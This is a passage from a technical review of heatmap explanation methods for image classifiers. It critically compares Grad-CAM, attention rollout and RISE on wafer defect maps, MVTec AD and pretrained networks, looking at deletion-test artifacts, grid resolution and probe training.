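| ViT | 0.221 | 0.093 | 0.689 | 0.818 |
| Swin | 0.432 | 0.096 | 0.480 | 0.823 |
| ResNet | 0.486 | 0.091 | 0.531 | 0.858 |
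| DenseNet | 0.544 | 0.130 | 0.501 | 0.823 |

RISE beat the matched explainer in all eight comparisons, and its deletion AUCs were similar across the classifiers. When RISE chose the pixels to delete, ResNet's probability fell just as fast as the ViT's. This answers the objection that the less accurate ViT might rely on fewer pixels, which would be quicker to delete. Grad-CAM missed evidence that the convolutional networks relied on.

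Deleting pixels in RISE's order lowered the probability much sooner. RISE and the deletion test both turn pixels black, which may favour RISE, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.091 and 0.486.

This result fits poorly with the native-readout hypothesis. RISE uses no information from inside the network, so if distance from the decision mechanism limits faithfulness, RISE should have the lowest limit. Jia and colleagues reply that the hypothesis concerns only the relative order of explainers designed for particular architectures. That avoids a contradiction, but it means closeness to the network's operations is a poor general guide to choosing an explanation. They recommend RISE for offline audits, where 4,000 runs of the classifier per image are feasible, and a random baseline for checking Grad-CAM on convolutional networks. They still recommend Grad-CAM for quick reviews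 of those networks, even though it did not clearly beat chance on these wafers.

The networks' RISE scores are similar, so the gaps between the matched results came more from the explainers than from the architectures. Which property of the explainers was responsible remains unclear, because using RISE for every network removes the difference between attention-based and gradient-based explanations but also makes all the heatmaps the same resolution, since RISE used an 8×8 mask grid throughout.

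### Four cells against 256

Resolution may explain much of Grad-CAM's failure without any appeal to indirect reading. Swin's last feature maps have only 2×2 cells, and the standard designs of ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 lead to the same size for a 64×64 image, because both halve the resolution five times:

$$\frac{64}{2^5} = 2$$

The reported parameter counts support this calculation. DenseNet's 6,956,809 parameters exactly match the standard network with one input channel and nine classes, and ResNet's 11,219,793 match the standard network plus ordinary CBAM modules. This is not proof, because parameter counts do not depend on how far a filter moves at each step. But developers who adapt a ResNet to small images usually also shrink its first filters, which would have changed the count.

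Grad-CAM's map of a wafer therefore almost certainly had four values, while rollout's had 256. Software usually enlarges a map like Grad-CAM's by interpolating between its cells. Interpolated values cannot exceed the largest of the four, so the peak always includes a corner of the image. The map cannot peak only in the centre, even if the network relies entirely on a cluster of failed chips there.

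The heatmaps are consistent with this account. ResNet's showed nearly the same blob in the upper left for all nine classes, and DenseNet's usually showed one in a lower corner. Jia and colleagues call these maps "quadrant-locked" and conclude that Grad-CAM reflects gradient paths specific to each model. In one example with a central defect, Grad-CAM on DenseNet highlighted the lower left, while occlusion on the same network highlighted the centre.

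A peak in the corner is especially harmful in this test. The wafer is round and the image is square, so about 21% of the pixels lie outside a disc that fills the frame. These pixels are already zero, so deleting them changes nothing. With linear interpolation from a 2×2 grid, the highest scores fill a block of 16×16 pixels in one corner, and about two thirds of that block lies outside the disc. A Grad-CAM order would therefore start by removing many empty background pixels. That fits the tiny early drops for ResNet and Swin, but fits DenseNet's drop of 0.11 less well.

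The deletion AUCs for individual classes point the same way.

| Class | ViT, rollout | Swin, Grad-CAM | ResNet, Grad-CAM | DenseNet, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.719 | 0.873 |
| Center | 0.073 | 0.411 | 0.367 | 0.476 |
| Donut | 0.091 | 0.357 | 0.312 | 0.384 |
| Edge-Loc (cluster at the edge) | 0.157 | 0.428 | 0.644 | 0.712 |
| Edge-Ring | 0.094 | 0.553 | 0.762 | 0.641 |
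| Loc (cluster elsewhere) | 0.246 | 0.619 | 0.548 | 0.745 |
| Scratch | 0.348 | 0.440 | 0.596 | 0.428 |
| Random | 0.105 | 0.282 | 0.309 | 0.318 |
| Near-full | 0.189 | 0.190 | 0.195 | 0.151 |

In a 2×2 map, the middle of the image gets the average of the four cells, so it tends to rank near the middle of the order. If the probability stays high until the central cluster disappears, the AUC should be near one half, and for "Center" it was 0.37 to 0.48. Rollout had no advantage for "Near-full", where nearly every chip has failed and location hardly matters. Jia and colleagues also attribute this result to the lack of fine spatial detail.

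The claim that Grad-CAM is distant from the ResNet's computation is doubtful, because at the last layer of such a network it decomposes the logit nearly exactly. But a cell's contribution may not show which pixels mattered. Each cell in the last layer of a ResNet-18 has a receptive field 435 pixels wide, so it can respond to the whole wafer, and average pooling gives the same logit whichever cell holds the evidence. The upper-left cell may therefore have supplied most of the score even if the upper-left part of the wafer contributed nothing.

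### What the grid leaves unexplained

Having only four cells per map does not explain why ResNet's maps peaked in the same corner for every class, or why Swin had a better deletion AUC than the convolutional networks. Jia and colleagues place Swin between the ViT and the convolutional networks in spatial detail, but if all three Grad-CAM maps had 2×2 cells, Swin's was no more detailed than the other two. Swin also had the worst insertion AUC of the four models.

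Using a finer layer doesn't reliably help either. *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (2023) found that Grad-CAM became significantly worse when applied to progressively earlier layers, which have finer grids. *Poly-CAM* (2022) combines late and early layers instead. On a ResNet-50, whose last grid normally has 7×7 cells, this lowered the deletion AUC only from 0.31 to between 0.27 and 0.29.

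The benefit of higher resolution can be larger. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) reports a deletion AUC of 0.164 for its method on bird photographs, compared with 0.409 for the best competing method. Its method highlights edges and small parts, whereas the competing methods interpolate coarse maps. But it also computes importance differently, so resolution is only one possible reason for the gap. None of these comparisons starts from a grid as coarse as 2×2, where low resolution is probably most harmful.

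One could easily measure the effect of resolution in the wafer networks by averaging rollout's scores within each quadrant, enlarging the four averages as for Grad-CAM, and repeating the deletion test. If rollout then scored no better than a random order, the coarse grid would be enough to explain Grad-CAM's scores. Jia and colleagues suggest training a ViT with patches eight pixels wide, "matching CNN spatial resolution", but that would still give 64 patches. Matching Grad-CAM's 2×2 grid would require patches 32 pixels wide.

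All five predictions hold to some extent in the tests with black pixels, but the results do little to favor the hypothesis over the simpler account. A 2×2 grid would also put rollout ahead of Grad-CAM and give Swin results like those of the convolutional networks. It would stay the same from seed to seed and stop mattering when every network gets a RISE map. For the prediction about accuracy, the order from best to worst macro-F1, an average of per-class scores, was DenseNet, ResNet, Swin and ViT, and the order by deletion AUC was exactly the reverse. Jia and colleagues treat this as evidence that accuracy and faithfulness are independent, but a perfect reversal would be unlikely if they were. With four networks, it would still occur by chance one time in 24, so the data can't settle whether the two are related.

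### Grad-CAM on the transformer

When Grad-CAM was applied to the ViT itself, which has 256 patches, the deletion AUC was 0.492, close to the random order's 0.480 and far from rollout's 0.211. This is the best evidence that resolution alone does not explain rollout's advantage. Jia and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from reading attention, not from the ViT or its small patches.

The result shows that small patches do not guarantee a good score, but large cells could still lower the score. A heatmap can fail because it has too few cells or because its values are wrong, and Grad-CAM may have failed for different reasons on the ResNet and the ViT.

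There is also a technical reason to doubt the comparison. MMPretrain's *Class Activation Map (CAM) Visualization*, the guide to a tool for drawing these heatmaps, warns against applying Grad-CAM to the output of the last attention block in a network with a class token. Such a network computes its logits from the class token alone, as *Attention Guided CAM* (2024) also explains, so each patch's gradient is zero after the last block and the heatmap is blank. Cheng (2025) adds that this design leaves the other vectors in the last layer untrained.

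One figure from the wafer experiment shows such a blank Grad-CAM map for the ViT, with the comment that this is "expected for a non-CNN architecture". If the maps in the ablation were also blank, the ablation compared rollout with deleting pixels in an arbitrary order rather than with an explanation, and that arbitrary order alone would give a score near 0.48.

A fairer version would use the last block's first normalisation layer, as MMPretrain does in its ViT example. There, the patches can still influence the class token through attention, so their gradients need not be zero. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) list six places in a transformer block where Grad-CAM could take its features. The user must also decide how to treat the class token and the attention heads. They examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or related methods to vision transformers.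 Most did not fully describe how they had adapted the method, and a score for "Grad-CAM on a ViT" means little without those details.

### Splitting the gap

In a second ablation, Jia and colleagues replaced rollout with the class token's attention to each patch in the last layer. The deletion AUC was 0.367 on average, and 0.340, 0.401 and 0.359 for the three seeds. They use this intermediate score to divide the gap of about 0.30 between rollout and Grad-CAM on the convolutional networks:

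$$0.492 - 0.367 = 0.125, \qquad 0.367 - 0.211 = 0.156$$

The first difference, 42% of the gap, is meant to be the benefit of reading attention directly. The second, 52%, is meant to be the benefit of combining all 12 layers. The remaining 6% is attributed to the effects of the two changes not being exactly additive.

However, successive differences always add up, and these two total 0.281, the distance from Grad-CAM to rollout on the ViT. The missing 0.02 is the difference between Grad-CAM on the ViT and on the convolutional networks. More importantly, all three ViT heatmaps start from the same 256 patches, so the calculation would attribute none of the gap to resolution, however much resolution mattered. If the Grad-CAM maps were blank, the 42% measures the benefit of having any informative map, not the benefit of attention over gradients.

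Jia and colleagues caution that the split depends on the order of the steps and applies only to this dataset. They call the design a 2×2 ablation, but it omits one of the four combinations, a gradient-based method that uses all layers. Chefer and colleagues' class-specific version of rollout would come close to that combination, since it uses gradients in every layer.

The 52% is better supported than the 42%. Rollout and last-layer attention both use attention weights at the same resolution, and rollout did clearly better. Combining the layers therefore helped on this network, at least with black pixels, which is consistent with the original argument for rollout.

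### Black wafers and blurred wafers

Deleting a chip from a wafer map by filling it with black cuts a hole in the wafer, because zero already means background. The wafer's shape is itself a clue to the class. Tolani (2026), in *Hidden Clues in WM-811K*, trained the same convolutional design on four versions of 25,513 defect maps in eight classes.

| Version of the wafer maps | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
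| Layout only, with every failed chip changed to a working one | 0.383 |
| Failed chips shuffled across the wafer | 0.580 |
| Failed chips shuffled at about the same distance from the centre | 0.744 |
| Original | 0.856 |

Tolani puts the score for guessing at 0.125, so the layout alone was informative. For "Edge-Ring", the layout gave an F1 of 0.900, compared with 0.972 for the original maps. A possible reason is that some products, each with its own layout, are prone to particular defects.

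This does not prove that a network trained on complete maps uses the layout. The clue may be weaker in the experiment by Jia and colleagues, because they stretched every map to 64×64 pixels, while Tolani kept nearly all maps at their original size. Rollout often highlighted spots near the edge of the wafer, and Jia and colleagues suggest that the ViT was attending to the boundary rather than to evidence for the class. But if layout helps to predict the class, the boundary may be part of that evidence.

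Jia and colleagues repeated the deletion test for the matched explainers on one seed per architecture, replacing pixels with values from a blurred copy of the wafer image instead of zeros.

| Network and matched explainer | Deletion AUC, black | Deletion AUC, blurred |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

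With blurring instead of black, rollout drops from first to third and ResNet moves from third to first. Jia and colleagues suggest this is because rollout highlights small, scattered patches. Blurring mixes each patch with its neighbours, so a compact cluster of failed chips may remain visible, whereas black removes it completely. Blurring would damage Grad-CAM's large connected areas more. Rollout may therefore score lower because it is precise.

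That is plausible, but blurring causes another problem on these maps. The pixel values are codes: 0 for background, 1 for a working chip and 2 for a failed chip. Blurring averages neighbouring values, so it can turn a failed chip at the edge of the wafer into something like a working one. Jia and colleagues had avoided smooth interpolation for this reason when they resized the wafers. Blurring also creates fractional values that no real wafer map contains.

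Changing failed chips to working ones would be a useful third fill, because it removes the defect without cutting a hole or creating a new value. It would leave working chips unchanged, so it could test only whether a heatmap finds the failed chips that matter. RISE already does something similar by accident, because its smooth masks multiply the pixel values and a failed chip under a half-dimmed part of the mask gets the code for a working chip.

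The blurred test did not include RISE, so its lead over every matched explainer on these four networks has been shown only with black pixels. In that test, its highest deletion AUC was 0.130, well below rollout's 0.221. The order of the matched explainers is less certain, because changing the fill overturned it on the same trained networks.

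## Does the ranking hold for pretrained classifiers?

On the wafer maps, RISE beat the architecture-matched explainer on all four networks. When Jia and colleagues repeated the comparison on photographs, using pretrained versions of the same architectures, the ranking nearly reversed. RISE had the worse deletion score on three of the four networks, and attention rollout fell from first to last among the matched explainers. The scores suggest that the deletion test worked poorly on these photographs, so the reversal may not mean that pretraining changed which explanations are faithful.

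### Good and defective products

MVTec AD is a public dataset of 5,354 photographs of 15 kinds of object and material, including carpet, leather and transistors. Pixel-level masks mark the defects. Jia and colleagues pooled all 15 kinds into two classes, 4,096 good items and 1,258 defective ones, and resized the photographs to 256×256 pixels. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned each once on 70% of the photographs. Balanced accuracy was 94.4% for DenseNet, 93.7% for Swin, 91.9% for ResNet and 87.2% for the ViT.

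They scored heatmaps for 200 defective test photographs, but a test set of the size they describe should contain only about 189, so one of the reported numbers is probably slightly wrong. As with the wafers, RISE used 4,000 masks on an 8×8 grid, and the tests replaced pixels with zeros.

| Network | Explanation | Deletion AUC | Insertion AUC | Overlap with the defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Grad-CAM | 0.413 | 0.846 | 0.133 |
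| ResNet | RISE | 0.886 | 0.905 | 0.165 |
| Swin | Grad-CAM | 0.509 | 0.909 | 0.102 |
| Swin | RISE | 0.709 | 0.927 | 0.162 |
| DenseNet | Grad-CAM | 0.671 | 0.944 | 0.141 |
| DenseNet | RISE | 0.938 | 0.937 | 0.206 |
| ViT | Attention rollout | 0.770 | 0.855 | 0.244 |
| ViT | RISE | 0.656 | 0.792 | 0.116 |

Lower is better for deletion, and higher is better for the other two measures. RISE's deletion AUCs, which had all been close to 0.1 on the wafers, now ranged from 0.656 to 0.938. Combining the layers still helped the ViT, since the class token's attention in the last layer alone had a deletion AUC of 0.857.

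Jia and colleagues suggest that the change comes from differences in the networks' features. On the wafers, all four networks learned from the same simple patterns, so their features were comparable and RISE gave similar scores. Pretraining on ImageNet may give networks quite different features, in which case RISE's scores would differ too. They also suspect that the ViT's attention was only partly aligned with the decision it learned during fine-tuning. They present this as one plausible explanation and acknowledge that the ViT's lower accuracy or the change of task could also be responsible. They did not compare the networks' features directly.

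They also describe the three Grad-CAM results as "native" methods beating RISE, although they called Grad-CAM a post-hoc proxy in the wafer experiment, where it lost. Their hypothesis is hard to test if they classify Grad-CAM differently depending on whether it wins.

### Deletion against the other measures

The claim that the matched explainers beat RISE on three networks depends on the deletion scores. RISE has the better insertion AUC on ResNet and Swin, and rollout does on the ViT. DenseNet is the only network where the same method, Grad-CAM, wins on both measures, though its insertion lead is just 0.007.

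The overlap scores conflict with the deletion scores even more consistently. On all four networks, the explanation with the worse deletion AUC overlapped more with the defect. Jia and colleagues discuss this only for rollout, and conclude that the ViT's attention is "spatially aware but not decision-precise". They may be right, because a classifier need not rely on the marked defect, but the same pattern would appear if the deletion test gave heatmaps worse scores for highlighting the defect.

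The overlap scores are low partly because of how Jia and colleagues calculated them. They highlighted the half of each heatmap's pixels with the highest values, then divided the intersection of this area and the defect mask by their union. For a defect that covers 10% of the image, a perfect heatmap would score only 0.20 and a random one 0.09.

Jia and colleagues did not report a random-order baseline for these photographs, but the insertion AUC minus the deletion AUC is a partial substitute. Deleting the top-ranked 30% of pixels leaves the other 70%. Inserting pixels in the reverse order and stopping at 70% produces exactly the same image. With the same fill, the deletion AUC of an order therefore equals the insertion AUC of its reverse:

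$$\mathrm{Ins}(\text{order}) - \mathrm{Del}(\text{order}) = \mathrm{Ins}(\text{order}) - \mathrm{Ins}(\text{reverse order})$$

The difference measures how much better an order is than its reverse, and it averages zero for random orders. In the random-order tests on the wafers, it was between −0.02 and 0 for each network. The table below gives the difference for the eight pairs. The original study does not include this calculation.

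| Network | Insertion minus deletion, matched explainer | Insertion minus deletion, RISE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.433 | 0.019 |
| Swin | 0.400 | 0.218 |
| DenseNet | 0.273 | −0.001 |
| ViT | 0.085 | 0.136 |

The difference for RISE was between 0.69 and 0.77 on the wafers, but here it was close to zero on ResNet and DenseNet, so RISE's order was hardly better than its reverse. On DenseNet, both AUCs were about 0.94, which means the network gave a high probability almost throughout, whether the top-ranked or bottom-ranked pixels disappeared first. Grad-CAM's order did matter on DenseNet, so the network was not completely insensitive to which pixels were missing.

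### A blank patch can look like a defect

The probabilities are probably high because blanking out part of a product makes it look defective. Suppose a classifier outputs "defective" whenever an image contains a scratch or a blank patch. Deleting the scratch leaves a blank patch in its place, so the probability stays at 1. Every heatmap, even one that marks the scratch perfectly, then gets a deletion AUC of 1. Every heatmap also gets an insertion AUC of 1, because the image contains a blank area until the last step.

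With two classes, the network must classify a blank image as either good or defective. On the nine-class wafer task, removing the evidence for one defect could shift the probability to any of the eight other classes.

The colour of the blank areas is also uncertain. Jia and colleagues normalised the photographs using ImageNet's average colours, so the blank areas are mid-grey if they set pixels to zero after this step and black if they did so before.

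Their test of RISE's mask size gives direct evidence that one network classified a blank image as defective. They repeated the RISE experiment with finer grids on 50 photographs.

| Network | RISE deletion AUC, 8×8 grid (200 photographs) | 16×16 grid (50 photographs) | 32×32 grid (50 photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.886 | 0.893 | 0.839 |
| Swin | 0.709 | 0.855 | 0.795 |
| DenseNet | 0.938 | 0.960 | 0.939 |
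| ViT | 0.656 | 0.989 | 0.914 |

The ViT's score of 0.989 is too high for a network that considers a blank image good. The test had 20 steps, each removing 5% of the pixels. Even if the probability of "defective" stayed at 1 until the last step and then fell to $b$ for the blank image, the area under the curve, with straight lines between the steps, would be

$$1 - \frac{0.05}{2}(1 - b)$$

If $b$ were 0, the AUC could not exceed 0.975, and an average of 0.989 requires $b$ to be at least 0.56. The completely blank image is the same for every photograph, and the ViT labelled most defective products correctly, so the ViT must have classified the blank image as defective. We cannot conclude the same about the other three networks from their scores, although DenseNet's are easiest to explain that way.

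Jia and colleagues conclude that the coarse 8×8 grid does not explain RISE's poor results. But the finer grids were not a fair test, because a finer grid needs more masks and they used 4,000 masks throughout, while the number of cells rose from 64 to 1,024. They also scored the finer grids on 50 photographs and the 8×8 grid on 200. The ViT's jump from 0.656 to 0.989 is so large that the 8×8 result should be recalculated on the same 50.

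If blanking makes products look defective, it distorts the deletion test for both RISE and Grad-CAM. It also distorts RISE's heatmap, because RISE hides about half of the photograph in every run. If nearly all the masked photographs get a high probability of "defective", the map consists mostly of the average mask and sampling error. Grad-CAM's heatmap avoids this problem because it is made from the original photograph. This would explain why RISE did worse than Grad-CAM on three networks, without assuming any difference between pretrained and newly trained features.

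The explanation is incomplete, because Grad-CAM's deletion AUC of 0.413 on ResNet means that blanking its highest-ranked regions did lower the probability for much of the test. The full deletion curves would help check this, since the probability should dip and then rise if the network classifies a blank image as defective. Repeating the test on good products would also help, because the same tendency would make the probability of "good" collapse at the first blank patch and give every heatmap an excellent deletion score.

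A better fill would be the same area from a photograph of a good item, if the two items are in the same position. This would remove the defect without adding a new one.

### What else changed

Even if the scores were reliable, they could not isolate the effect of pretraining, because almost everything else changed as well.

| | Wafer maps | MVTec AD |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Random | Pretrained on ImageNet |
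| Images | One channel with three possible values | Colour photographs |
| Size | 64×64 | 256×256 |
| Classes | 9 | 2 |
| Labelled images | 172,950 | 5,354 |
| Training runs per architecture | 3 | 1 |
| Images tested | All classes equally | Defective only |
| Last grid in standard ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 and Swin | 2×2 | 8×8 |

The last row matters most for Grad-CAM, which may have failed on the wafers largely because its heatmap had only four cells. On the photographs it had 64, so it could separate the middle of the image from the corners. That alone could have improved its scores, regardless of the starting weights. The ViT's heatmap probably gained no detail, because the standard pretrained model uses patches 16 pixels wide, which gives 256 patches, the same number as on the wafers.

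Training the convolutional networks on MVTec AD from random weights and repeating the tests would separate these causes. This would not work for the ViT, which did barely better than guessing without pretraining.

Jia and colleagues report that RISE had the worse deletion AUC on three of the four pretrained networks. They still recommend using RISE to validate explanations of pretrained models, but its explanations would need checking too.

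### The same network with and without pretraining

Cedro and Chlebus ran a more controlled comparison as part of their study of 11 networks. They trained one ResNet-50 from scratch and fine-tuned another that had been pretrained on ImageNet, using the same three datasets for both: photographs of pets, chest X-rays for detecting COVID-19, and chest X-rays for detecting a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). All three tasks had two classes, and all images were greyscale and 224 pixels wide. For the pretrained network, they first trained only the last layer, then trained all layers at a low learning rate. They repeated everything with three random seeds and examined 200 test images per seed.

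Their five explanation methods included Grad-CAM and one perturbation method, feature permutation. Feature permutation replaces a 16×16 patch with the patch at the same position in other images and records how the output changes. This avoids blank patches, but the new patch may not fit its surroundings. The results below give relevance rank accuracy, the share of top-ranked pixels that lie inside the human-drawn mask, for the two ResNets.

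| Dataset | Average share of image inside the mask | Grad-CAM, scratch | Grad-CAM, pretrained | Feature permutation, scratch | Feature permutation, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 0.297 | 0.373 | 0.458 | 0.328 | 0.372 |
| COVID-19 | 0.181 | 0.229 | 0.266 | 0.279 | 0.292 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.019 |

Grad-CAM was ahead on the pets and feature permutation on the COVID-19 X-rays, with or without pretraining, so the type of image affected which method led more than the starting weights did. Pretraining did move Grad-CAM's highest scores towards the pets and the infected areas.

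The pneumothorax results show that a better classifier does not necessarily have better-placed heatmaps. Pretraining helped the classifier separate the two classes, raising the area under the ROC curve from 0.77 to 0.87, but Grad-CAM's score stayed at 0.017, close to chance.

Cedro and Chlebus made 60 comparisons between pretrained and scratch-trained networks across all methods, datasets and localisation measures. Of the 30 that showed a statistically significant difference, 15 favoured pretraining, and in the other 15 the scratch-trained network did as well or better. These totals combine results for a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 pretrained on chest X-rays, which failed to converge on two of the three datasets. For the ResNet-50 alone, eight of the 12 significant differences favoured pretraining, three favoured training from scratch and one was a tie.

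The effects were mostly small. For Grad-CAM on the pets, the effect size was 0.20, meaning a randomly chosen heatmap from the pretrained network scores higher than one from the other network about 60% of the time.

These scores measure localisation, not faithfulness. If pretraining leads a network to rely more on the animal and less on the background, Grad-CAM's overlap with the animal will rise even if its maps are equally faithful to both networks. Testing whether the heatmaps became more faithful would require altering the images in the same way for both networks.

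Cedro and Chlebus also replaced the weights in ten randomly chosen layers and measured how much the heatmaps changed, on a scale from 0 for no change to 1 for maps with no correlation. The change was larger in the pretrained ResNet-50 than in the one trained from scratch, at 0.90 versus 0.59 for Grad-CAM and 0.99 versus 0.86 for feature permutation. They interpret this as evidence that the pretrained network's heatmaps depend more on what the network learned, but replacing the weights may simply have changed that network's outputs more.

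The study can't show how pretraining affects explanations of vision transformers, because both of its transformers were pretrained. Its Grad-CAM maps for them are also doubtful. Cedro and Chlebus took the maps from a normalisation layer after the last attention step, where the patches' gradients are zero if the network classifies from the class token alone. The results on the pets fit this problem, since the two transformers scored 0.313 and 0.315, only slightly above chance, and shuffling all the pixels changed their Grad-CAM maps by 0.000.

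### Publicly available models

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 methods on three kinds of pretrained network: a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and the image half of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. The study used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten sets of medical images, including tissue samples, CT scans and ultrasound. Occlusion was the only perturbation method. "Pretrained" here means that the weights were available to download. The ResNet-50 tested on ImageNet, for example, had also been trained on ImageNet, so the benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining either.

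They ranked the methods on six measures and averaged the ranks. Grad-CAM came fourth overall on the ResNet, first on the transformer and second on CLIP, while occlusion came third, fifth and first, respectively. The summary may be unreliable because its average ranks don't match the detailed results. For example, Grad-CAM's average rank on the ResNet with ImageNet photographs is 2.67 in the summary but 4.50 in the detailed table.

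Whether Grad-CAM or occlusion scored better depended on the network, the images and the measure. On ImageNet with the ResNet, Grad-CAM was much better at insertion (0.630 against 0.248), but occlusion was better at deletion (0.073 against 0.165, where lower is better). With the transformer, Grad-CAM did better on both measures. On the ten medical datasets, occlusion with the ResNets beat Grad-CAM on insertion in seven and on deletion in six. With the transformers, Grad-CAM did better on insertion in six datasets, but occlusion did better on deletion in six.

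Some of these results have the same weakness as the MVTec AD scores. On breast ultrasound images with the ResNet, occlusion had an insertion AUC of 0.864 and a deletion AUC of 0.913. A simple gradient map had almost the same scores, 0.855 and 0.915. Both methods appear to do very well on insertion and very badly on deletion, probably because the network's output stayed high whichever pixels were missing.

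On the same ultrasound images with the transformer, the gradient map's insertion and deletion AUCs averaged 0.338 and 0.335, each with a standard deviation of 0.45. For values between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.335, the standard deviation can't exceed

$$\sqrt{0.335 \times 0.665} \approx 0.47$$

and it reaches that limit only if every value is 0 or 1. The probability must therefore have stayed near 1 for about a third of the images and dropped to near 0 almost immediately for most of the others. This would happen if the network put nearly every altered image into the same class. An image's score would then depend on its original class, and the heatmap would hardly matter.

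Kowsar and colleagues attribute the differences between the transformer and CLIP to how the models learned, because they say both have the same architecture and patches 32 pixels wide. But their list of model files gives a patch width of 16 pixels for the ImageNet transformer. For the medical images, they used separately adapted versions of both models. The rankings may therefore differ because of the patch size or the adaptation, not only because CLIP learned from text.

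## Why can pretraining and fine-tuning change an explanation's quality?

Changing only the last layer of a pretrained network can transform a heatmap without changing any predicted probability. Pretraining also affects earlier layers, and in large vision transformers it can make the class token attend to patches of empty background.

### Identical probabilities, different heatmaps

Suppose a probe computes the logit for class $c$ as $o_c = w_c^{\top} h$, where $h$ contains the averages of the last feature maps. Adding the same vector $v$ to every class's weights changes the logits to

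$$o'_c = (w_c + v)^{\top} h = o_c + v^{\top} h$$

The extra term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax:

$$p'_c = \frac{e^{o_c}\, e^{v^{\top} h}}{\sum_j e^{o_j}\, e^{v^{\top} h}} = \frac{e^{o_c}}{\sum_j e^{o_j}} = p_c$$

This holds for every possible image, including masked ones. The class activation map does change, however:

$$\sum_k (w^c_k + v_k)\, A^k_{ij} = M^c_{ij} + \sum_k v_k A^k_{ij}$$

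The added map can highlight anything the feature maps respond to. The earlier example had one feature map for fur and one for snow. The table below compares it with a shifted probe that subtracts 1.5 from both snow weights.

| | Top left (fur) | Top right | Bottom left (snow) | Bottom right (snow) | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wolf", original probe | 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| "Husky", original probe | 8 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 1 |
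| "Wolf", shifted probe | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Husky", shifted probe | 8 | 0 | −8 | −8 | −2 |

The wolf logit exceeds the husky logit by 3 in both probes, so with only these two classes, the wolf probability is 0.95 in each. The shifted probe's wolf map highlights only the fur, yet setting the snow feature to zero would lower the wolf probability to 0.27 in either probe. In the shifted probe, this drop would come entirely from the husky logit, which would rise from −2 to 2 while the wolf logit stayed at 1.

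The difference between the two maps doesn't depend on $v$. Subtracting the husky map from the wolf map gives −4, 0, 8 and 8 for both probes, which correctly identifies the snow as the reason for preferring "wolf". With many classes, one can subtract the average map over all classes. The gradient of the probability doesn't depend on $v$ either, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probability unchanged, but this gradient becomes very small when the network is confident.

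Gairola and colleagues' two equivalent probes scored 65.7% and 11.9% on the grid pointing game. The second score is barely above the 11.1% that a map with evenly spread attribution gets on a 3×3 grid.

RISE weights its masks by the class probability, so with the same masks it gives both probes exactly the same map. If it used logits, the maps could differ, because $v^{\top} h$ changes from one masked image to the next. The same applies to LIME, which can explain either output, so comparisons of its heatmaps for different probes are hard to interpret unless the researchers state which output they used. A RISE map of the probability and a Grad-CAM map of the logit also explain different quantities, which may have contributed to the reversal on MVTec AD.

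### What the probe learns to output

Ordinary training does little to determine $v$. The usual loss for a softmax classifier is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. Its gradient with respect to the weights of class $j$ is $(p_j - y_j)\,h$, where $y_j$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The $p_j$ and the $y_j$ each add up to 1, so these gradients add up to zero over the classes. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the average weight vector at its random starting value. Weight decay, a common addition that steadily shrinks the weights, pulls this average towards zero.

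Binary cross-entropy instead treats each class as a separate yes-or-no decision. It converts each logit into a probability with the sigmoid function, $1/(1 + e^{-o})$, so adding a constant to all the logits changes these probabilities. Suppose a photograph of a car gets a logit of 5 for "car" and 2 for "wolf", with no other classes. Softmax gives "wolf" a probability of only 0.05, so the cross-entropy loss is already small. The sigmoid gives it 0.88, a large error that training will correct by pushing the wolf logit below zero. This should help in the grid pointing game, because the wolf map is then less likely to contain positive scores in a cell that shows a car.

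Gairola and colleagues froze each network's weights and compared a probe trained with cross-entropy to one trained with binary cross-entropy, so that only the probes differed. The networks had been pretrained with supervised learning, CLIP, or one of three self-supervised methods that need no labels (MoCo, BYOL and DINO). With binary cross-entropy, the localisation score of layer-wise relevance propagation rose from 52% to 92% on DINO and from 19% to 51% on CLIP.

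Attention rollout gained only 0.4 to 4.8 percentage points. Plain rollout does not use the logits, so a new probe cannot change its map for a given image. The gains must come from something else, perhaps a different selection of test images or a version of rollout that takes the class into account.

Gairola and colleagues conclude from a range of networks and explanation methods that the probe's loss mattered much more than the pretraining method. The results for DINO and CLIP alone would not support that, because changing the loss raised the scores by 40 and 32 points, while DINO scored 33 points higher than CLIP with one loss and 41 higher with the other. Retraining the probe is sound practical advice either way, since it takes far less compute than repeating the pretraining.

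Unlike the shifted pair, probes trained with different losses are different classifiers, so better localisation may again partly reflect a change in what the classifier uses. A developer who wants to keep an existing softmax classifier can average the weight vectors across classes and subtract that average from each class's weights. This removes the arbitrary shift without changing any probability.

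### Attention on empty background

Attention maps became popular as explanations partly because of DINO, whose last attention layer tends to pick out whole objects even though the network is trained without labels. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that DINO was an exception. Its successor DINOv2, the supervised DeiT-III and the text-trained OpenCLIP all had isolated peaks in their attention maps, often in uniform background such as sky.

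In the largest DINOv2 model, about 2% of the patches had final vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These outliers emerged around layer 15 of 40 and only after a third of the training. Of the six model sizes, only the three largest had them. They occurred at patches that closely resembled their neighbours, where the network could discard local detail with little loss of information.

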